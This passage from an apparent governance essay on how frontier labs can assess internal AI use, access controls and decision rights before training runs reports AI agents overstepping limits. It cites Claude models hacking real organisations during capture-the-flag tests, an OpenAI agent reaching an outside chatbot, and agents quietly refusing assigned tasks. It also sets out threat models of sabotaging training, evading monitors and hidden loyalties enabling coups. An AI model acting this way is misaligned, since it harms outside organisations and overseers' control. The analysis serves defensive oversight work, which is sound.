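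Their main public evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the scores of the October 2026 models would have come about a year later. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

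Staff surveys supported the same conclusion but deserve less weight. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a figure that came partly from informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had objected to this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the remaining risk was acceptable. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and that its survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how AI affects their productivity.

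METR also listed weaknesses in its own estimate. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade, with messier work speeding up less. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent jump look bigger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

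The largest obstacle for an outsider is that Anthropic could redact anything it liked, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. The finding still seems more likely right than wrong, since METR had no evident reason to exaggerate and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

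On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold and had called that judgement uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi is less charitable. He thinks the company could not confidently rule out the threshold for Mythos 5.2 when METR had just estimated a near doubling. METR's figure was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two close in ability.

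A lab planning a training run has to make the same kind of judgement about a model it cannot yet test. The filing is a good precedent for writing the forecast into the rule, so that controls on a use start when the lab expects the model to be capable of it. The pace of change is another reason to do this. Anthropic went from "not reached" to "met" in about three months, while Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

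### Why AI research is the hardest use

When a model helps build its successor, a mistake or a piece of sabotage can pass into the next model, whereas most misuse does its damage and then stops. Staff may also be using the same model to check for such problems. The lab gains more from this use than from any other, so it would lose the most by pausing it.

Clymer and colleagues drew up two thresholds for labs' use of AI agents in their own research after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries. A lab reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is a thought experiment about whether the lab would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

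Anthropic is plausibly at or near that point. If AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, removing it would cut the pace from roughly 2 times the original to 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. Losing half the researchers would probably slow progress by less than half, because the remaining researchers could still use the computers. So the two losses are similar, and nobody outside the company can say which is bigger.

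By this threshold, according to Clymer and colleagues, an AI agent with bad aims could do harm through several of the uses in an ordinary inventory. While generating training data, it could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the next model. It could falsify the results of a safety experiment or add bugs that delay one. If its job is to grade other models, it could fail to report what they do wrong. It could also divert computing power from experiments to its own projects. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do the work, and that they be able to detect agents misusing computing power. They add that developers shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Each research row in the inventory therefore also names a person who can explain what the agents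 did without asking them.

Threshold Two is more extreme, and Clymer and colleagues accept that it may never come. AI agents would cross it if they could quickly, say within a year, improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, meaning enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. A stolen copy could go on improving in the thief's hands. Developers should by then be able to protect their software from well-resourced attackers and from the AI itself, and should quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risk that emerges.

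*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice and that fear of it could lead to bad policy. But it also says humans must keep actual, not just nominal, control over how AI develops its successors. That distinction is a good reason to split "AI research" into more than one row. An agent that fixes bugs in a plotting script and an agent that chooses what goes into the next model's training data need different rules, and a single row would be either too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

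### What labs disclose

Outsiders have seen very little of this. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of April 2026 California required quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice called for a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used". The EU wording is close to a use inventory, but neither text specifies which facts a company has to give. The voluntary statements that Charnock and colleagues found were brief. OpenAI had mentioned that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic had said that staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's development.

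Their own list is longer. On use, it covers the kinds of task the models do, how long they typically work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Each would make a good extra column in an inventory. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes. They also pick out four disclosures as giving the most value for the least burden. These leave out the kinds of task, the most basic information about use, though the omission is understandable because a list of tasks could reveal a lab's methods to its competitors.

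In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In September the company began publishing regular figures on its research, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises. Claude was leading 26% of AI research and development work in August, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was not working fully autonomously in any area the company measured. About 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it happened. The monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A slower system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

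Those numbers are informative, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar ones. They come from a prototype index that the company built from its own Slack messages and documents, so they are a self-assessment too. They measure how much work the models do, but don't cover which work is off limits.

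### Permitted uses or forbidden uses

The use policy turns the lab's inventory of planned uses into rules. The policy can list permitted uses and ban any other use until someone approves it, or it can list forbidden uses and allow everything else.

Lists of forbidden uses are short and easy to remember and publish. Charnock and colleagues give some possible entries: putting code into live systems without a person involved, unsupervised access to customer data, a model changing its own weights, and access to the computing cluster. But a lab can only forbid uses that somebody has thought of, and staff with a new and very capable model will think of uses the policy's author didn't. Some entries also stop making sense as models improve. An agent that runs experiments needs the computing cluster, so a flat ban on access wouldn't last long. The lab would do better to limit how much computing power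 an agent can use before a person approves more.

Lists of permitted uses handle unforeseen uses better, because someone has to approve each new use. But they slow down exploratory work, and if approval takes two weeks, people will describe a new use as one already on the list.

A lab can use a permitted list for some uses and a forbidden list for others. A permitted list makes sense where a single mistake is hard to undo, which covers helpful-only versions, checkpoints, and anything that can change training data, training code or weights. A forbidden list is enough when staff use the finished model, with its safeguards on, for emails and ordinary programming. This limits the delay to a few dozen people whose work justifies it. The arrangement depends on the lab keeping the two groups of uses separate, and they tend to merge over time.

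### How an inventory goes out of date

A use can grow long after someone approved it. Claude's share of research leadership rose from under 1% in February to 26% six months later. Growth like that needn't break any rule, because "research assistance" describes both figures. Managers may also miss it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in an earlier version of its 10 November filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always promptly identified a significant acceleration and might fail to again. The remedy is to approve an amount along with the purpose, such as 500 agents working for up to four hours without a person, and to require a new request for anything more.

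Exceptions also tend to get longer and more common. Suppose a security engineer gets the helpful-only version of the model for a week because the normal one refuses to write a test attack. The week becomes a month, a colleague asks for the same access, and by autumn forty people have it and regard it as a standard tool, much as NASA's managers came to see foam falling off the shuttle as normal. Every exception should have an expiry date, and the lab should renew it at most twice.

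Sometimes a model is used outside the rules without anyone asking for an exception. Webull, a brokerage that carries company news, reported that Anthropic had disclosed one such case, in which models ran without the safeguards the company required for biological risks. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. In another case, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. A good test of the column on dependent work is whether it shows who would find out, and when, if the model quietly stopped doing the job.

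The inventory is most likely to miss small tools that staff built for themselves. An engineer might connect a checkpoint to the team's chat channel, or write a script that sends the model every new document overnight, without thinking of it as a deployment. Either tool could show restricted material to people without permission, as RAND's researchers warned about coding assistants. The lab will find some of these tools by asking staff and more by checking usage records, because every query uses computing power and comes from some account. METR got Anthropic's figures for spending on AI agents over time, so a lab can evidently produce them. Someone should check that each account that used the model last month has a row in the inventory.

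## Checking who can reach the model and its training

A lab assessing itself needs to know which accounts could run the model, copy it or change what it learns, including accounts that don't appear in usage records, because a thief or saboteur may need access only once. The lab can work this out before training by drawing up an access map that lists everything worth protecting and, for each item, who can read it, who can change it, and how the lab would find out if somebody did either without permission.

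### What goes on the map

The access check covers the model's weights and checkpoints, as well as the things that shape or constrain the model. These include the training data and code, the reward system (software that scores the model's attempts at a task so that training can reinforce the good ones) and the evaluations that measure what the model can do. They also include the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation, and safety settings such as filters that block dangerous answers and monitors that watch what the model does.

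At the invented lab, the map might look like this:

| Asset | Who can read it | Who can change it | How the lab would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | 40 people | The training software, and anyone who can alter it | An alert when a copy leaves storage |
| Training data | Most researchers | The data team, outside suppliers, and AI agents that write examples | A record of where each batch came from |
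| Training code | 900 engineers and their coding agents | Any engineer, with one reviewer | The review history |
| Reward and evaluation systems | Most researchers | 60 researchers, with no reviewer | It wouldn't |
| System prompts | Anyone, since the lab publishes them | Fifteen people on the product team | An hourly comparison of the live text with the approved text |
| Safety settings | Safety and product teams | Engineers on night duty, who can switch off a filter in an emergency | A message to the head of safety |

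The main danger to the weights is read access, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. Reading a published system prompt reveals no secrets, but a single edit to it changes every conversation from then on.

Training data is harder to guard than weights. Few legitimate transfers out of a training cluster are large, so a lab can make weights harder to steal by capping outgoing traffic. But it has to let in enormous amounts of data, and a few poisoned examples that could sabotage the model are easy to miss.

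The invented lab should worry most about its reward systems, as real mistakes at Anthropic show. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If training also scores the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever scores well, so labs try to keep the reasoning out of the reward. Delaney and colleagues count at least two separate occasions on which Anthropic accidentally included it, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much this had changed the way the finished Mythos Preview reasons. A deliberate change of the same kind might be just as hard to spot.

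The official list of people who can open a file is usually incomplete. Suppose a lab has given 40 people permission to read its checkpoints. Another list allows 60 engineers to log into the machines that run the model, so that they can fix faults at night, and 12 administrators can add anyone, including themselves, to either group. If 15 of these people are in two groups and the rest are in one, 97 people can reach the model. To find them all, the lab starts with the file and checks who can log in as each account that can read it, and who can grant that account's permissions. Backups, contractors' machines and the system that issues passwords need the same check.

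### Stopping people from taking things

The usual controls against theft start with least privilege, which gives people only the access their current task requires. Access tiers apply the same idea to whole groups. A lab can also limit how much data leaves its network and disable employees' accounts when they leave. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how well these controls work against a patient employee.

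According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google engineer Ding moved more than two thousand pages of confidential documents about the chips and software Google uses to train large models from its network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and began founding his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

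A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His sentence is one year minus a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

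Ding's lawyers argued that Google had guarded the documents too loosely for them to count as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence pointed out that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some had no confidentiality notice. The defence had a strong incentive to make Google sound careless, and the jury convicted Ding anyway. But the law requires only reasonable measures, which is much less than a frontier lab needs. The US Department of Justice's indictment described the agreements staff had made not to keep confidential documents, and their security training. These measures help in court after a theft, but they don't prevent someone from taking a file.

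Least privilege would have reduced what Ding could take, but he could still have taken the files his job required. Limits on the volume of outgoing data can keep model weights from leaving, but two thousand pages of text is tiny by comparison, so to protect documents the lab also has to watch where files go. A monitor could flag a steady flow of files to an employee's private account over nearly a year.

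Closing Ding's accounts on his last day would have been too late to stop his uploads, the last of which he made about eight months earlier. A lab should still close accounts when people leave, including contractors' accounts, and change any shared passwords they had. It should also review a person's downloads over the previous year when they resign.

Prosecutors also alleged, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that Ding had not told Google about either Chinese company, and that while he was in China he had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office. In a self-assessment in 2021, Google would therefore have had to ask how many people could open these files and why, what happens when someone copies them to a private account, who checks for undisclosed outside jobs, and whether anybody compares badge records with where an employee logs in from.

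### Stopping people from changing things

Two-person control is the main defence against a harmful change, since a lone insider then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Elon Musk's company xAI had a review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, but in the early hours of 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt of the version that replies to posts on X. That version began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes.

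xAI explained that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). In a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, the company said its review process "was circumvented in this incident". It didn't identify the employee or disclose how the change had happened, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, which also says that users of X had reported the strange replies.

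Outsiders can't tell whether the employee bypassed a technical barrier or ignored a custom. A lab can check its own controls in one evening by asking an engineer to try to publish a harmless change, such as an extra blank line, without a reviewer. If the change goes live, the lab doesn't have two-person control, even if its policy requires it.

xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review, and it published the prompts so that outsiders could read them. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) called this a first for a frontier company. Two months later Grok was posting replies with Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that this time xAI traced the problem to an update to other code feeding into the bot. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that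 some of the prompt text xAI blamed had never appeared in the published history, and that the company was updating that history by hand.

xAI's fixes in May seem to have concentrated on the prompt, when Grok's behaviour also depended on code elsewhere. An assessment done before either incident would have had to list every route by which text can reach the model's instructions and ask who could use each one alone at three in the morning. It would also have had to ask whether anything compared the live instructions with the approved ones, so that the company heard about a change before its users did.

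Even a working two-person rule has gaps. Reviewers who see thirty requests a day start approving them without reading them. Most systems need an emergency override, and whoever administers the approval software can usually switch the rule off. A lab can narrow the last two gaps by having someone outside the team review every override, and by requiring a second person to approve changes to the approval software.

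Logs are the fallback when prevention fails, provided that the people they record can't edit them. The usual arrangement is to send each record immediately to a separate system whose administrators have no access to the model. This makes it hard for insiders to hide what they did, and the prospect of discovery should deter some people. It does little to stop someone who plans to flee.

### Counting people

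Delaney and colleagues suggest figures that would let a regulator track all this each quarter. They ask roughly how many employees and contractors can query the model, how many can fine-tune it (train it further on new data, which can remove its safeguards), and how many can access the weights. Retired models count too if they are still highly capable. They also ask how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards.

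These counts are useful when compared with the inventory of planned uses. If 70 people at the invented lab can open the helpful-only model and the inventory lists four evaluators, someone has to explain why the other 66 have access. Their access is easiest to remove before the training run, while nobody's project depends on the new model.

Delaney and colleagues also ask how many people the lab has flagged for worrying behaviour and how it responded. A background check at hiring would probably not have helped with Ding, whom Google hired in 2019. Reuters reports that, according to prosecutors, he began stealing three years later, when a Chinese company was courting him. Vetting is therefore more useful if the lab repeats it. Staff also need a confidential way to report being approached or threatened, as Delaney and colleagues recommend.

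Another proposal is that labs report every breach of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. The count is easy to misread, because a lab of 2,000 people that reports no breaches in a year probably isn't recording them, while a lab that reports fifty may have made it easy to own up. If managers treat a high count as a failure, staff will report fewer breaches without behaving any better.

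### Insiders that a standard leaves out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard for the model's weights, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Anthropic aimed it at thieves such as criminal hacking groups, but not at the most capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders".

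Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the insider requirement about a week before announcing the new protections. He read the new wording as excusing the company from guarding against any employee who already had access to systems that process the weights. On that reading, the standard doesn't cover the people with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

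The exclusion remained nine months later. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company wrote that stopping such insiders needs "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". They take such insiders to include people working with a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic deserves some credit for saying this publicly, since a lab that quietly assumed its staff were trustworthy would look safer on paper. But a self-assessment should still list a threat the lab can't yet stop as a residual risk, with the number of people it covers and a date for reconsidering it. Otherwise, the people who decide whether to start training may see only a statement that the lab meets its standard.

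### Access nobody meant to give

An access map can also be wrong about what the model itself can reach, especially when another company runs the tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations said they hadn't noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

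The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a hacker hunts for a hidden piece of information on a practice network. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection on, and that Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. This is Anthropic's own account, and METR was still investigating in September. The incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, but each involved someone else's computers.

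Anthropic found a fourth case in August, when it was gathering material for METR and came across a batch of transcripts that its search had missed, SecurityWeek reports. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the original search had covered only tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online. The company widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

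Logs help only if a lab has a reason to read them. Anthropic had a complete record of the January incident for about seven months before anyone examined it, and a competitor's embarrassment prompted the review.

Before the tests, an assessor would have needed to ask what the test computers could reach, and who had last checked by trying to connect from inside. In its inventory, the invented lab says that staff will try out checkpoints on "a sealed test computer with no internet", but this is an assumption until someone has tested the computer.

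The map must also cover partners. All four cases arose in tests built by one outside firm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards. It would have been better to settle those requirements before handing over the models.

### Why AI agents count as insiders

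The American government's definition of an insider threat doesn't require bad intentions, which nobody has shown the models in these cases had. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers an insider who does harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The paper reduces it to two elements, authorised access and an action that causes damage. An AI agent can meet both elements.

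Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network published a memorandum in June about US agencies and contractors that have let models into classified networks. They found that most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the vetting and monitoring required for staff may not apply to the models working beside them. An AI lab can easily have the same gap, and can look for it by checking whether each rule about "employees" also covers agents.

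Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, and monitoring them continuously, with the power to block harmful actions. They also want further controls that prevent harm even when a model gets past the tests and the monitor. They also say an agency should decide in advance which behaviour should make a model lose its access, and who reviews the case. A lab could write such a rule before the training run, since it would be harder to write during an incident, with engineers waiting. The rule might be that if an agent uses a password that nobody gave it, every copy of that model loses access to the computing cluster the same day.

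The memorandum goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, so they are likely to share any flaw. Prison and dismissal don't deter them. They are also easier to study, because a lab can put the same model through the same temptation a thousand times and keep a full record, which no employee would tolerate. But much of the evidence of serious misbehaviour comes from artificial tests, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not behave the same way in real work.

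If a coding agent works under the account of the engineer who started it, it can access everything she can, and the log records its actions as hers. Giving the agent its own account, with only the permissions its task requires, avoids both problems. Delaney and colleagues add that labs should report whether models can raise their own permissions, and should assess any AI system that helps run the access controls.

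Rules for two-person control also need rewriting. If one copy of a model proposes a change and another copy approves it, this is closer to one person checking their own work. People can't approve everything when tens of thousands of agents are at work, so the lab has to choose a short list of actions that always need human approval. I expect the list to include exporting weights, altering the reward system and editing the monitor's instructions.

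### What tight access costs

All of these controls slow someone down, and they often slow safety researchers the most. Work on monitoring and controlling AI needs the most capable model available, because a smaller one may not show the behaviour under study. Researchers who examine a model's internal activity need to export large amounts of the data that an outgoing limit is meant to block. If a lab cuts access evenly across the company, it may lose the help of some of the people most likely to notice a problem with the model.

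Slow approval undermines access controls, as it does a list of permitted uses, because engineers share accounts and keep permissions they no longer use for fear of never getting them back. A lab should therefore measure its approval times as well as count the people with access. For routine work, software can grant access within minutes and withdraw it that evening, which is more restrictive but less annoying than a permanent permission. Many experiments can also use an older model, or a tool that lets researchers run the new one without being able to copy it.

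Biologists have faced a similar trade-off for longer. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax. American laboratories must now register before they hold the most dangerous pathogens, record what they have and who can get to it, and admit government inspectors. Everyone with access must pass an FBI check. For the highest-risk pathogens, laboratories must also keep assessing whether their staff are suitable.

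In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues tried to measure the cost of the rules brought in after the attacks by looking at publications on anthrax and Ebola. Research grew overall and collaboration mostly widened, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much public money as before. Papers per dollar is a crude measure, and the large increase in funding after 2001 may have produced fewer papers per dollar even without the rules. Still, a similar drop in efficiency would matter far more to an AI company with competitors a few months behind than it did to government-funded biologists.

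The comparison fits well in one respect. A scientist can grow a new colony from a trace of bacteria, much as an engineer can copy a file, so a correct inventory doesn't prove that nothing has left the building. The comparison fails on who controls access. A university president can't give a scientist who failed the FBI's check access to anthrax, whereas an AI company draws up its own access list.

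## Examining who decides, and what restrains the people at the top

An AI lab draws up its own access list and inventory of uses, so both are only as good as the rules about who can change them. The lab therefore also needs a map of decision rights, which records who can propose each important decision, who can veto it, who is told about it, and what happens when those people disagree.

### Mapping decision rights

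The map needs a row for at least five decisions. The invented lab might fill it in like this:

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who can veto it | Who hears about it | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Head of training | Head of safety | The board, at its next meeting | The chief executive decides |
| Allow internal use | Head of training | Head of safety | All staff, that day | The chief executive decides |
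| Grant an exception | Any manager | Head of security | Nobody | The chief executive decides |
| Change the safety framework | Head of safety | The board | The public, when it takes effect | The old text stands |
| Stop a run or withdraw a model | Anyone | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The head of safety seems to have a veto over starting a run, but the chief executive settles any disagreement, so in practice the head of safety only gives advice. Some companies may want that, in which case they should write "advises" in the table. The safety framework is better protected, because the board must agree to any change. The lab could protect the start of a run in the same way, by requiring both the head of safety and the chief executive to sign before a run begins.

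Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out who makes which decisions. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, approve each risk report and decide what development or deployment follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. They need both bodies' explicit approval if their case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger because competitors' models are dangerous too. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

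The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It also doesn't name anyone to judge whether the argument about competitors plays a big enough role to require the board's approval. The rule on redactions is better designed because no single person can prevent it from applying. If any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks the public version of a risk report leaves out too much, that judgement counts on its own, and for the most capable models it triggers an outside review.

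Risk reports come out every three to six months and aren't tied to particular training runs. The officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but a lab copying this policy would have to add a row for the decision to start a run.

Changes to the framework also need watching. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the framework. April's version, for example, let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the change log (Anthropic, 2026). February's version loosened a central promise. Anthropic had committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it now treats some of those measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That may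 be right, but a rule change can still remove a safeguard. Before adopting a new version, a lab can apply it to the last ten decisions and list any that would have come out differently.

AI agents make it harder to tell who decides, because they may write the recommendation that a person signs. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found that people still make the important go/no-go decisions at frontier companies. But they cite a trial in which participants' AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. They want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside the company, or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering such a list but hasn't said what would be on it.

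A lab can test whether its approvers use independent judgment by adding a few deliberately flawed proposals to the ones they review and counting how many they reject. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. As Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, people are more careful when they suspect a test, so the rejection rate in ordinary reviews is probably lower.

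### Stopping a run, and reporting a problem

The invented lab never settled who can stop a run. It would probably find this out during an incident, when delay does the most harm. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. According to the timeline that Pistillo and colleagues quote, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but nobody ended the run for another two and a half hours.

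A good stopping rule lets anyone on duty pause a run without permission and requires two senior people to restart it. False alarms would waste some computing time, but the lab can usually resume from the last checkpoint. The rule should also cover what happens if nobody answers an alert. For example, the alert could go to the head of safety after 30 minutes and to a named board member after two hours. The lab should rehearse this at night, with real phones.

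A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 transcripts a week, people would take nearly two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the lab should decide beforehand how many flags in a day would make it pause everything. Some incidents will also spread outside the company, and Stix and colleagues recommend that labs work out emergency procedures with governments in advance.

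They also propose two permanent bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the usage policy. The board could sensibly decide which uses to allow, while the team monitors use and reports back. Having both helps, because a board that meets once a month can't notice an agent using a stolen password, and a monitoring team that reports only to the head of research may have trouble getting the research paused. But if the chief executive appoints all the members of both, they add little restraint.

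Staff often know about a problem before the board does. Anthropic's policy lets employees report suspected breaches, anonymously or by name, to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't work for the safety officer. Complaints about the safety officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and the company promises not to retaliate and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from speaking about safety. It has also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

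A lab copying these rules should extend the board-member rule to complaints about the chief executive, and specify a non-executive board member. It can test the channel by having someone report an invented breach and timing how long the report takes to reach the board. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer on the data team who notices a strange file may not qualify, so the lab's own policy should cover her.

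The safety lead's independence depends on who can dismiss them, who sets their pay and budget, and whether they can speak to the board without the chief executive in the room. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the company's scaling policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about breaches. That gives one person a lot of power over the rules. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders. A co-founder is harder to push aside than a hired manager but has more to lose if the company falls behind.

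### Why leaders belong in the threat model

These procedures work best when the people at the top want them to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) makes the fullest case for planning as if they might not want this. It argues that coups are hard because anyone trying to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and many may refuse. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check if they obeyed one person.

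To give a model a hidden allegiance today, an executive at an AI company would need help from several skilled people, any of whom might object or tell someone. Once AI systems do most of the research, the executive could ask them to do it instead. Executives are also well placed to demand a version of the model without safeguards or monitoring, perhaps to raise productivity, and their staff would find it hard to refuse. Each model could then pass the allegiance on to the next one it helped build, until a compromised model was running military or government systems. An army that tested the model before buying it might miss the allegiance, because earlier models could have spent months preparing it to pass.

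Forethought describes a scenario that could happen without a plot, in which a lab trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers say these would slow the work down. Planting a hidden loyalty in the next model may not be illegal, so the system would do it if an executive asked.

The scenarios all assume much more capable AI than existed in April 2025, as Forethought said. Since then, the part of the argument about staff has come closest to being true. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do at leading companies. No one has shown that any lab executive has planned such a scenario, and AI systems don't run armies. But a lab can already count the people watching its training process,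 and it needs enough of them that someone would notice a strange change.

The hardest objection to safeguards is that a leader who wanted to seize power could remove them first. This could happen, but there are still several reasons to have them. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be removed without another party's consent. A leader would also struggle to find an excuse for removing a safeguard that barely slows anyone down. And many people would abuse power if they had an easy chance but wouldn't work to create one, so it helps to prevent the chance from arising. These reasons are convincing for opportunists but much less so for a determined leader with a loyal board. Against such a leader, the most a self-assessment can do is make the removal visible, for example by requiring that every change to the access rules be sent automatically to all the directors.

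Readers discussing *AI-enabled coups* online raised another objection. If an AI could seize a country and then hand power back to the person who gave the order, that would be evidence that AI does what people want, so a human takeover might replace an AI takeover that would otherwise have happened. One commenter replied that a human takeover would mostly replace futures with no takeover of either kind. Someone staging such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't use many people to check it, which would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

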